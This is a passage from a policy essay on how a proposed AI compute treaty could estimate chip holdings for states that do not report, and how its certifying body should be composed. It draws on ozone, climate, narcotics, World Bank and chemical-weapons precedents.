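The threat worked the first time the members came close to using it. In 1995 the compliance committee recommended moving Mauritania to the heavier class until it sent its data, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995). Victor reports that Mauritania sent the data within days, before the members could adopt the decision.

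One country is weak evidence, but reporting by other countries also suggests that the threat of losing their class led states to report. By 1996 every developing country with a long-standing programme from the fund had reported the baseline data it needed to keep its class. Countries faced no such penalty for missing yearly data, and in 1995 about half of all members had not reported theirs for 1993. But the fund had also paid for the baseline surveys, often by hiring consultants to do them, so the threat was not the only cause, and Victor thinks the money mattered more.

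In 1995 five developing countries that had reported their data were above the limit of 0.3 kilograms per head, and two of them got back below it by changing their figures. Kuwait said that its halon figure contained a typing error, and the committee recommended moving it to the lighter class, backdated almost two years to 1 January 1994. Lebanon disputed the population figure the secretariat had used to calculate its consumption per head. The committee preferred the best available data but agreed that it might respect a figure that a sovereign state had submitted and supported.

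The members later became gentler. In 2002, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/14*, thirteen temporarily classified countries had never reported any consumption or production, though twelve of them had received help with collecting data. The members urged them to report. A year later, *Decision XV/17* noted that Cambodia, Nauru, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Suriname had done so, which ended their temporary status. Cape Verde, São Tomé and Principe and Somalia still had not, and neither had Guinea-Bissau, which had joined in November 2002. The other five of the original thirteen were on neither list.

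All four countries that had not reported had received help, but the members only urged them to report again and let them keep the lighter class. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/17* lists nine countries whose 2003 data were still missing in late 2004, and none of the four is among them. Waiting therefore worked too, though more slowly than the threat to Mauritania. Guinea-Bissau's data showed why the delay mattered. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/24* puts its 2003 CFC consumption at 29.4 tonnes, 12 percent above its baseline of 26.3.

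A drafting flaw in the two-year limit may explain some of this leniency. The limit ran from the decision's adoption in 1994, so on a plain reading it had expired before many of these countries joined, but the members kept classifying newcomers temporarily. In 2004 they gave the same mild treatment to Afghanistan and the Cook Islands, noting in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/18* that both had joined recently and that the Cook Islands had not yet received help. An AI treaty should count the limit separately for each state, from the day that state misses its deadline.

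Two years would also be far too long for chips. If State A's stock kept growing at its earlier rate, it would more than triple by the end of the longest extension.

### Corrections under the same decision in 2026

Governments still use the correction rule from 1994. The Ozone Secretariat notes that the five countries whose revised 2024 figures fell to or below their limits, including Mozambique and Eritrea, all made their corrections under this rule. Its July 2026 *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* adds that Eritrea, Panama and Zambia had already corrected their 2025 figures and were within their limits.

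Under the rule, a correction cannot change a country's class for that year, but it can still clear the country of a breach. In an AI treaty, the figure's main effect would be to set a state's tier, so the members would have to decide whether a correction can change that tier. They could allow corrections in both directions for a short period, perhaps 60 days, and ask for purchase records whenever a correction would move a state into a different tier.

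The ozone committee already asks for such records when a country wants to change its baseline, the figure used to set its later limits. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025), the committee had considered twelve requests to change hydrofluorocarbon baselines in ten years and approved two. Most of the others failed because the governments could not document their imports.

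Some governments had avoided this test by labelling their data "provisional". The committee could not judge compliance from provisional figures, and a country could replace them later without proving anything. One table listed 18 countries with such data. In July 2025 the committee decided that the secretariat would stop recognising the label. By then Côte d'Ivoire had withdrawn its provisional figures to wait for a survey, which left it in breach of its duty to report for 2023. An AI treaty could likewise treat every declaration as final unless the state corrects it under the rules, while still allowing a tier to be provisional.

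Five countries had sent hydrofluorocarbon data before they were obliged to, and the secretariat asked them whether the figures were official. The same committee also decided that if a country did not answer by 1 September 2025, its figures would count as official.

States that fail to report data still face light penalties. In 2025 the members suspended trade in one group of chemicals with North Korea, the first time they had suspended a country's rights under the treaty. North Korea's own figures showed that it had exceeded the limits in its recovery plan in each of three years. Armenia, which had sent no data for 2024, was asked to send them by 15 September 2026. The cases differ in length and seriousness, but a government comparing them could conclude that it risks more by reporting incriminating data than by reporting nothing.

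The members have sometimes presumed a breach when data were missing. The Ozone Secretariat records that in 2002 they presumed Guatemala, Malta, Pakistan and Papua New Guinea to be in breach unless they clarified the matter. The four countries had not reported for a twelve-month control period, and their annual figures for 2000 or 2001 were above their baselines. The presumption seems fair because it rested on the countries' own figures, which covered some of the same months.

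### Kyoto's cautious adjustments

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let outsiders replace a faulty figure with one that was deliberately unfavourable to the country. Article 5 of the treaty provides for adjustments where a developed country has not used accepted methods to estimate its greenhouse gas emissions. Under rules adopted in 2005, teams of expert reviewers first told the government what was wrong and gave it about six weeks to fix the problem. If it did not, they calculated their own estimate for the missing or faulty part and multiplied it by a safety factor:

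adjusted emissions = reviewers' estimate × safety factor.

The factor depended on how uncertain the estimate was. For emissions during the years when limits applied, it rose from 1.02 for the most certain sources through 1.06, 1.12 and 1.21 to 1.37 for the least certain. For the base year, from which the limits were calculated, it ranged from 0.98 for the most certain sources to 0.73 for the least certain. Both sets of factors made the country's target harder to meet, so a government could gain by supplying a better estimate.

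Suppose exporters' records and the last inspection suggest that a silent State A has 930,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying that by a factor of 1.12 gives 1.04 million, which puts State A in the upper tier. If it actually has 820,000, it can return to the lower tier by filing a register that passes inspection. Even the largest factor would not move a silent state into the upper tier if its estimate were below about 730,000. A state with an estimated 20,000 H100-equivalents, for example, would reach only 27,400.

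Using the low end of a tracker's range would reward secrecy. A figure above the central estimate is fair here, because State A can replace it at any time with a declaration.

The method also works when only part of a declaration is missing. Suppose State A declares 640,000 civilian chips and leaves the military line blank. If reviewers estimate the military total at 300,000 with very wide uncertainty, the factor of 1.37 raises that estimate to 411,000 and brings State A's total to 1,051,000. State A could then keep the military figure secret if it accepted the upper tier.

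Kyoto's reviewers could not impose an adjustment on their own if the government objected. The enforcement branch of the treaty's compliance committee then had twelve weeks to decide the dispute. A government could later replace the adjusted estimate with a revised one if reviewers accepted it and the government submitted it no later than the inventory for 2012, the last year of the first commitment period. A country could lose the right to trade emission allowances if its adjustments exceeded 7 percent of its reported emissions in one year.

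The system suited developed countries that already produced detailed inventories. Reviewers usually had a fuel statistic or data from a neighbouring year to start from, but they might have much less for a military cluster.

### Narcotics estimates and unclassified countries

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs goes further by having an independent board supply missing estimates. Each year, governments estimate how much morphine and other controlled drugs they will need for medicine and science. If a government sends no estimate, Article 12 requires the International Narcotics Control Board, a panel of independent experts, to establish one as far as possible, working with the government where practicable. The board can also do this for countries outside the treaty.

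The estimate then limits what the country may import, and exporting members must not knowingly allow shipments above it, so a cautious estimate is a low one. The board generally starts from past figures, and it has cut the estimates of countries that send none of their own for years, to reduce the risk that drugs leak into illegal trade. A government can replace the board's estimate by sending its own, and can ask for a higher one during the year.

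For chips, the equivalent would be an import ceiling. If State A filed nothing, exporting members would refuse any shipment that took its estimated stock above 1,000,000. A state that buys all its chips abroad would probably file soon, but the ceiling would put little pressure on a state that makes its own, such as China. In the narcotics system, when officials fail to send a form, a low estimate can leave hospitals short of painkillers. A hospital in State A that wants chips to read scans might also go short.

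The World Bank leaves a country unclassified when it lacks usable income data. In July 2021 it stopped classifying Venezuela, until then an upper-middle-income country, because adequate national accounts were not available. The Bank can do this because it uses income groups mainly for analysis and decides who may borrow using separate categories. If a treaty attached all its duties to tiers, an unclassified state would be exempt from them.

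The four systems differ on the points that an AI treaty would have to settle:

| System | Who estimates | How cautious the estimate is | When it lapses | Whether its effects are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | The secretariat | No fixed margin | After two years, or up to four with help; one year after approved help | Partly: some contributions are cancelled, but approved projects continue |
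| Kyoto Protocol | Expert reviewers | Deliberately against the country | When reviewers accept a better figure in time | Yes, in the emission accounts |
| Narcotics treaty | The control board | Often low after long silence | When the government sends its own estimate, or at the end of the year | Only for the future |
| World Bank | Nobody | No estimate | When usable data appear | There is nothing to reverse |

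Kyoto's approach to caution suits State A best, but its approach to reversal is harder to copy. An emission account can be corrected years later. If State A spends a year in the upper tier by mistake, the treaty body can refund its licence fees, but it can't take back what foreign inspectors learned. A provisional upper tier could therefore start with extra reports and a limited right to count chips, with more intrusive duties added once the tier is final.

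### Incapacity and refusal

A government that sends no data may be unable to count its chips or unwilling to. The ozone committee learned something about why countries failed to report by asking them to explain in person. Victor found that by the end of 1995 it had invited countries in 16 cases of persistent failure to report. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. A deadline and the prospect of an awkward meeting had been enough to get some data from that half.

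Poverty was not a reliable guide to which states were unable to report their data either. Italy had severe bureaucratic trouble preparing its ozone data. Russia, a large producer, ignored repeated requests even for estimates. It supplied its baseline data only when the committee required them before approving a plan that Russia needed. Somalia, by contrast, had lacked an effective central government since 1991.

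The best test of whether a state should keep its old tier is whether it takes the easier steps open to it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/15* notes that countries without actual baseline data may submit their best possible estimates. A state that can't produce a full chip register could likewise send a rough total, name its largest data centres and accept a visiting team. If it does these things, it could keep its old tier for six months, with one extension if the visitors confirm that it needs more time. If it refuses, the cautious estimate should apply at once. States with estimates far below the threshold could have longer, since a mistake about them would do little damage.

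A disputed declaration needs slightly different treatment, because State A has done what the treaty asked. If exporters' records suggest 1,010,000 and State A declares 820,000, it could keep its old tier for up to 90 days while inspectors count. But if State A blocks the count, the cautious estimate should decide its tier, since State A can restore the better evidence by letting the inspectors in. Letting a state's own figure stand throughout the dispute, as the ozone committee was prepared to do for Lebanon, would give states a reason to prolong every dispute.

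### What would settle the choice

The narcotics board's records offer the best existing test of whether an unfavourable default changes what governments do. Researchers could take every country that sent no estimate, note whether the board cut its figure, and see how many sent their own the following year. The board tends to cut the figures of countries that have gone longest without sending an estimate, which are also the least likely to send one, so it would be fairer to compare countries just before and just after their first cut. If filings rise sharply after a cut, the default does change what governments do.

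The members would also need to know how often a cautious estimate of a state's chips is wrong. Trackers could estimate the holdings of a few dozen countries before their governments complete an audited count. Adding Kyoto's safety factors to those estimates and comparing the results with the audits would show how many honest states would have been placed in the upper tier by mistake. If there were only one or two, all with holdings close to 1,000,000, the members could adopt the cautious estimate. If there were ten, they would do better to keep states in their old tier for a few months and spend the money on sending people to count. If most governments that don't file have no working register, no default would make them file, and they would first need help with counting.

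## Who should sit on the certifying body, and why states would accept its findings

Suppose inspectors count 1,010,000 H100-equivalents in State A, whose government had declared 820,000. The government can accept the count and start drafting its licensing law. Or it can call the inspectors incompetent, complain that its rivals chose them, or deny that the treaty let them count military chips. If a few large members take its side, the count may have no effect even if it is accurate.

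The count is a technical determination, an expert finding of fact to which a treaty attaches legal consequences. State A's rivals have to believe such findings too, including any that leave State A in the lower tier. Suppose a rival gains 10 if both sides show restraint, loses 30 if it holds back while State A secretly races ahead, and gets nothing if it doesn't hold back. If p is the probability it gives to State A's certified figure being right, restraint pays when

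10p − 30(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.75.

With these invented numbers, a perfectly accurate certifier would fail if the rival were only 70 percent sure of its findings. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), adds that states can constrain AI development in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. The two arguments work together only if both governments regard the auditor as independent.

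### Qualities that pull against each other

David Cash and colleagues found in 2003 that scientific advice on environmental policy worked best when its users considered it credible, relevant and fair, and that efforts to improve one of these qualities often weakened another. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in 2006 that an international institution can be legitimate without being perfectly just or democratic, but that it should do better than the feasible alternatives, follow its own rules and give outsiders enough information to judge it.

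A certifier could earn acceptance through expertise, independence, fair procedure, representation and a record of being right. It would struggle to have all five.

The people who know AI chips best mostly work for companies that sell or buy them, so the most expert candidates are often not independent. Choosing members by region would raise a different problem. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures from the UN's telecommunication agency showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs. If the treaty divided seats by region, most would probably go to countries that will not come near the threshold for many years. Those members would have no tier of their own to protect, but State A could object that they were imposing duties they would never bear.

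Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that countries without leading AI companies have an advantage as verifiers, because a country that hosts them could be lenient with its own companies or use inspections to spy on rivals. It proposes Australia as a contributor to a multilateral body but acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Having no leading AI companies is therefore not enough for other states to accept a country as neutral.

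Treaties often neglect fair procedure. *Who Watches the Watchers*, an essay based on 128 arms control agreements, finds that monitoring powers and the burden of compliance rise together, while the power to contest a finding lags behind. State A should get a hearing, but it should be short because fair procedure takes time.

A new body also has no track record. If it got its first 30 test cases right, its true error rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It would need about 60 correct results in a row to bring that upper limit down to 5 percent.

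### Six bodies and their members

| Body | Who does the work | Number | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Committee for Development Policy | Experts in a personal capacity | 24 | The Secretary-General nominates them and the Economic and Social Council appoints them |
| Ozone treaty's technology panel | Volunteer experts | Over 150 | Governments nominate experts and appoint the co-chairs |
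| Ozone treaty's Implementation Committee | States | 10 | Regional groups nominate them and all members elect them |
| IAEA secretariat | Salaried staff | About 2,500 | The Director General |
| OPCW secretariat | Salaried staff | About 500 | The Director-General |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Experts in a personal capacity | 40 | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them |

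Experts who serve in a personal capacity are not supposed to take instructions from their governments, but they may still come from a country under review. Debapriya Bhattacharya, who leads the development committee's monitoring of graduating countries, is from Bangladesh, which is one of them.

Governments back the nominations of the ozone treaty's experts, but the experts can still report unwelcome facts. They compared reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, with atmospheric measurements and found a gap of 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes for 2023. The scientific panel estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the unexplained emissions came from eastern China. At the members' meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), Chinese delegates described their own search for the sources and asked why other countries weren't investigating at home.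 The members asked the panels for updated reports. Nobody's obligations depended on the finding, which probably made it easier to publish.

The work is also unpaid. The technology panel writes up to 18 reports a year, and one delegate worried about "collective burnout". Volunteers can write reports, but they could hardly count servers in dozens of countries every quarter.

Salaried inspectors can sit on the certifying body, and their employer can forbid them to take orders from their home governments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) limits most staff to seven years. The limit prevents anyone from becoming entrenched, but it also drives out experienced inspectors, and an inspector who will soon need a job in a ministry at home has a reason not to offend that ministry.

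The head of the staff is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, a year into his second term. Washington accused him of mismanagement. He said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there before the American invasion. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the post. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also let its Executive Council recall the head of the technical body. A certifier's head should serve one long term, and members should be able to end that term early only by proving misconduct to an outside tribunal.

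### How one empty seat stopped a committee

The Implementation Committee, the ozone treaty's compliance committee, has ten member states, two from each of the UN's five regional groups. Each state serves for two years. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary of background information on membership* (2026), each group decides which states belong to it, and the secretariat does not examine how the group picks its nominees.

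This arrangement broke down in November 2025. Kyrgyzstan complained that some members of the Eastern European group wanted to exclude it and four other Central Asian states after more than thirty years. The group sent no nominee for its open seat, so Czechia nominated itself. Russia objected that members should elect only states that a regional group had formally nominated, although the members had let Kazakhstan nominate itself to another committee the same evening. Twenty-four governments backed Czechia. Shortly after midnight, the members gave up and authorised an extraordinary meeting for the following July.

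The committee could not meet without its full membership, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026), so a dispute over one seat also held up four nominees whom nobody opposed. In July, Uzbekistan nominated itself and then withdrew, and the group agreed on Azerbaijan, avoiding what would have been an unprecedented vote. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) shows that the parties elected all five nominees by acclamation in a fifty-minute meeting.

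The quarrel had nothing to do with ozone. If a similar one stopped an AI certifier's work for eight months, State A's stock would grow from 820,000 to about 997,000 at its earlier rate.

The World Trade Organization had a worse breakdown. Its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, had seven seats and needed three members for each case. Appointments required consensus, and the United States blocked them until the body could no longer hear new appeals in December 2019. India had appealed a ruling on its export subsidies a few weeks earlier. The appeal was still unheard when India and the United States settled the case in 2023.

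An AI treaty can guard against this with procedural rules. Sitting members should stay until they are replaced, the body should be able to act with a few seats empty, and any seat not filled by consensus within 60 days should go to a vote.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General selected them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report. They do not carry out inspections, and no state's duties depend on their report.

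The United States still demanded a vote on the appointments, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. China voted in favour and asked the panel to make help for developing countries a core issue.

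The vote is a poor sign for a certifier under the UN. The country with the most AI computing power opposed a body that only summarises research, and it would presumably object more strongly to one that could change its legal duties.

Critics have also questioned the panel's independence because of its ties to technology companies and their funders. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by a former negotiator for developing countries, notes that four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Choosing only experts without such ties would be safer, but would exclude many of the people who have worked with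 the most capable systems.

Governments had argued over the panel's independence while designing it. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose way to guide the panel, and richer countries refused any such influence. The governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a resolution that left the panel's working methods vague. After the vote, Britain urged the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

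A certifier would have to adopt its rules before State A's count, because State A would say that any later rule was aimed at it.

The panel has at least worked quickly. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. That was less than five months after its members' terms began. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years for each round of reports, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. That process gives governments a reason to accept the science, but a chip count would be out of date by the time it ended.

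### Rankings that governments care about

The legal scholars Kevin Davis and Benedict Kingsbury and the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry argued in 2012 that rankings gain authority by turning contestable judgements into simple numbers. Governments then argue about the number instead of the standard behind it. That authority can be useful. The American government's yearly report on human trafficking, for example, puts countries in tiers. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in 2015 that countries became more likely to make trafficking a crime after the report began to cover them, especially if it gave them a poor grade.

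But the department that assigned the tiers also ran American diplomacy. Reuters reported in 2015 that the State Department's trafficking experts had disagreed with its diplomats over the tiers of 17 countries that year and prevailed in only three cases. The department moved Malaysia up from the lowest tier while the United States was negotiating a trade agreement that included it.

The World Bank had no treaty duties to attach to its Doing Business report, which ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared anyway, and some set up special offices to improve their rank. In 2020 employees reported irregularities in the data, and the Bank suspended publication. Its review of four countries found these differences:

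| Country and edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out why. Its September 2021 report described pressure on staff to improve China's rank, from the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and from aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim. At the time, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Staff reopened finished data and changed China's scores on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. The lawyers also found that a senior manager told staff to alter the data for the 2020 edition so that Saudi Arabia would replace Jordan as the most improved country.

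Georgieva, who headed the IMF by then, denied wrongdoing. The IMF's board found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role. The Bank closed Doing Business on the day it published the inquiry.

Seven places in a ranking apparently prompted that much pressure, and a change of tier would prompt more. The staff who produced the figures worked under managers who were raising money from the same governments. No final version was protected, so somebody could reopen the data after the calculation was complete. An AI certifier should have its own budget, with contributions fixed for several years, and should not sell advice to the states it classifies. It should also keep a permanent log of every change to a figure after the first calculation, recording who made it and why, and let outside auditors read the log.

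### The findings on Syria

A determined state can resist a finding even when the investigators have laboratories and witnesses, as Russia's dispute with the OPCW shows. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for two attacks with mustard agent. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, which ended in late 2017.

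The following June, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Russia, Syria and their supporters raised objections of several kinds:

- On powers, they said that the treaty let the OPCW establish whether an attack took place, and that only the Security Council could assign blame.
- On evidence, they said that investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples and witnesses from opposition areas.
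- On composition, they said that the teams lacked geographical balance.

Supporters of the new mandate replied that the treaty lets its members take the measures needed to ensure compliance, and that the investigators would report facts without acting as a court. Samples that the Syrian government had handed over also showed sarin, and laboratories matched impurities in the sarin to Syria's stockpile. Syria complained that the new team investigated remotely, but that was partly because Syria had refused to let the team into the country.

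These replies were strong but changed few votes. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia continued to reject the findings, including the later one on Douma, where secret evidence had made the dispute worse.

Russia has since lost influence over the organisation. In 2023 it fell one vote short of keeping its seat on the Executive Council, whose 41 member states oversee the staff, and it won only 51 votes in the latest election, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Members had reasons to vote against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but a government without a seat can more easily call the whole body hostile.

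The objection about powers is the easiest to prevent. The OPCW's members gave it the power to identify who used chemical weapons twenty-one years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, during a dispute about one country. An AI treaty should explicitly authorize the certifier from the start to count military chips, estimate how many are missing and name the state they belong to.

### Separating the finding from the consequence

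Many treaties let experts find the facts and leave states to decide what follows. Experts know how to count chips, but they have no special knowledge of how heavy a state's duties should be. Separating the two tasks also takes some pressure off the experts, since a government that can contest the consequences elsewhere has less reason to attack the count. It can also let a government accept an awkward fact without conceding the legal argument, as India did in its WTO subsidies dispute.

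The case against separating certification from reclassification is that politics still influences the second step, as it did when the General Assembly deferred Bangladesh's exit. On Syria, the joint team's findings went to a Security Council where Russia had a veto. If members had to vote on moving the United States or China to a higher tier, their votes might depend more on that month's trade talks than on the certified number.

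Automatic reclassification avoids most of this, because members fix the threshold and the duties in advance and the certifier supplies only the number. Members' political disputes are then about who the certifier should be, which is why the membership rules matter.

Some political check may still be necessary, because few governments would let an expert body make the final decision on a military matter. The WTO's "negative consensus" rule is a good model. Members adopt a dispute panel's report unless every one of them, including the winner, agrees to reject it. An AI treaty could make rejection slightly easier, letting a certified tier take effect unless three-quarters of members vote against it within 30 days. Members could then stop a gross error, but State A could not block its own reclassification alone or with a few allies.

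### A certifier that both Washington and Beijing might accept

In November, twelve researchers from China, the United States and Europe published a joint study of how Washington and Beijing could check each other's AI commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts by turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It then discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and ways for the two countries to develop verification tools that both trust. The researchers say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

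"State A holds fewer than 1,000,000 H100-equivalents" is already a concrete claim. Developing the counting method jointly would help states accept it. A government that has helped design the method and tried to break it will find it harder to call it a foreign trick later, though it could still object that the wrong people used it.

Salaried inspectors should therefore do the counting, and a small panel of experts serving in a personal capacity should hear objections to it. The panel could have nine members. The United States and China would each name one, and the other seven would come from states far below the threshold. To choose those seven, the whole membership could elect a list of 30 candidates, and each of the two powers could strike up to ten, leaving at least ten whom neither had rejected. Commercial arbitrators are often chosen in a similar way.

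No panel member would vote on their own country. A state would have 30 days to object to a count, and the panel would then have 60 days to decide. The inspectors' figure would stand unless six members voted to overturn it, so a divided panel could not stall the process. The panel would have to publish its reasons and any dissent, because a dissent does more damage if it is suppressed and then leaks.

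Smaller states may resent the right of the United States and China to strike names from the list. In return, both powers would be subject to the same counts as everyone else, which is more than they accept from the IAEA. More seriously, the two powers might strike every strong candidate and leave ten timid ones. Members could reduce that risk by requiring every candidate to have experience in auditing, inspection or chip engineering.

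### Testing acceptance before signing

Nobody knows how much the certifying body's membership affects whether a government accepts findings that go against it. An experiment could measure this by having officials and trainee diplomats from the United States, China and several smaller countries read the same file about a disputed chip count. Some would read that salaried inspectors made the finding, and others that a committee of states, experts serving in a personal capacity or a joint US-Chinese team made it. For half of each group, the finding would move their own country to a higher tier, and for the rest it would move a rival. All of them would then say whether their government should accept it.

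Detecting a rise in acceptance from 50 to 70 percent would take about 90 people for each version, or about 720 in all. Comparing countries would take more. The long negotiation over seats would be worthwhile if the choice of body shifted acceptance by 20 points among people whose own country lost. If it shifted acceptance by only two points, while winning or losing shifted it by 50, members should accept any competent body and work on the evidence and the penalties for ignoring it.

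People may answer differently when no real duties are at stake, so the organisers should also test the experts. They could give a trial panel 60 invented disputes with known answers, half of them involving the experts' own countries or close allies. The panel's error rate would be the first entry in its record. If the panel got the neutral cases right and the others wrong, the organisers would learn, before any treaty depended on it, that serving in a personal capacity was not enough to make the experts impartial.
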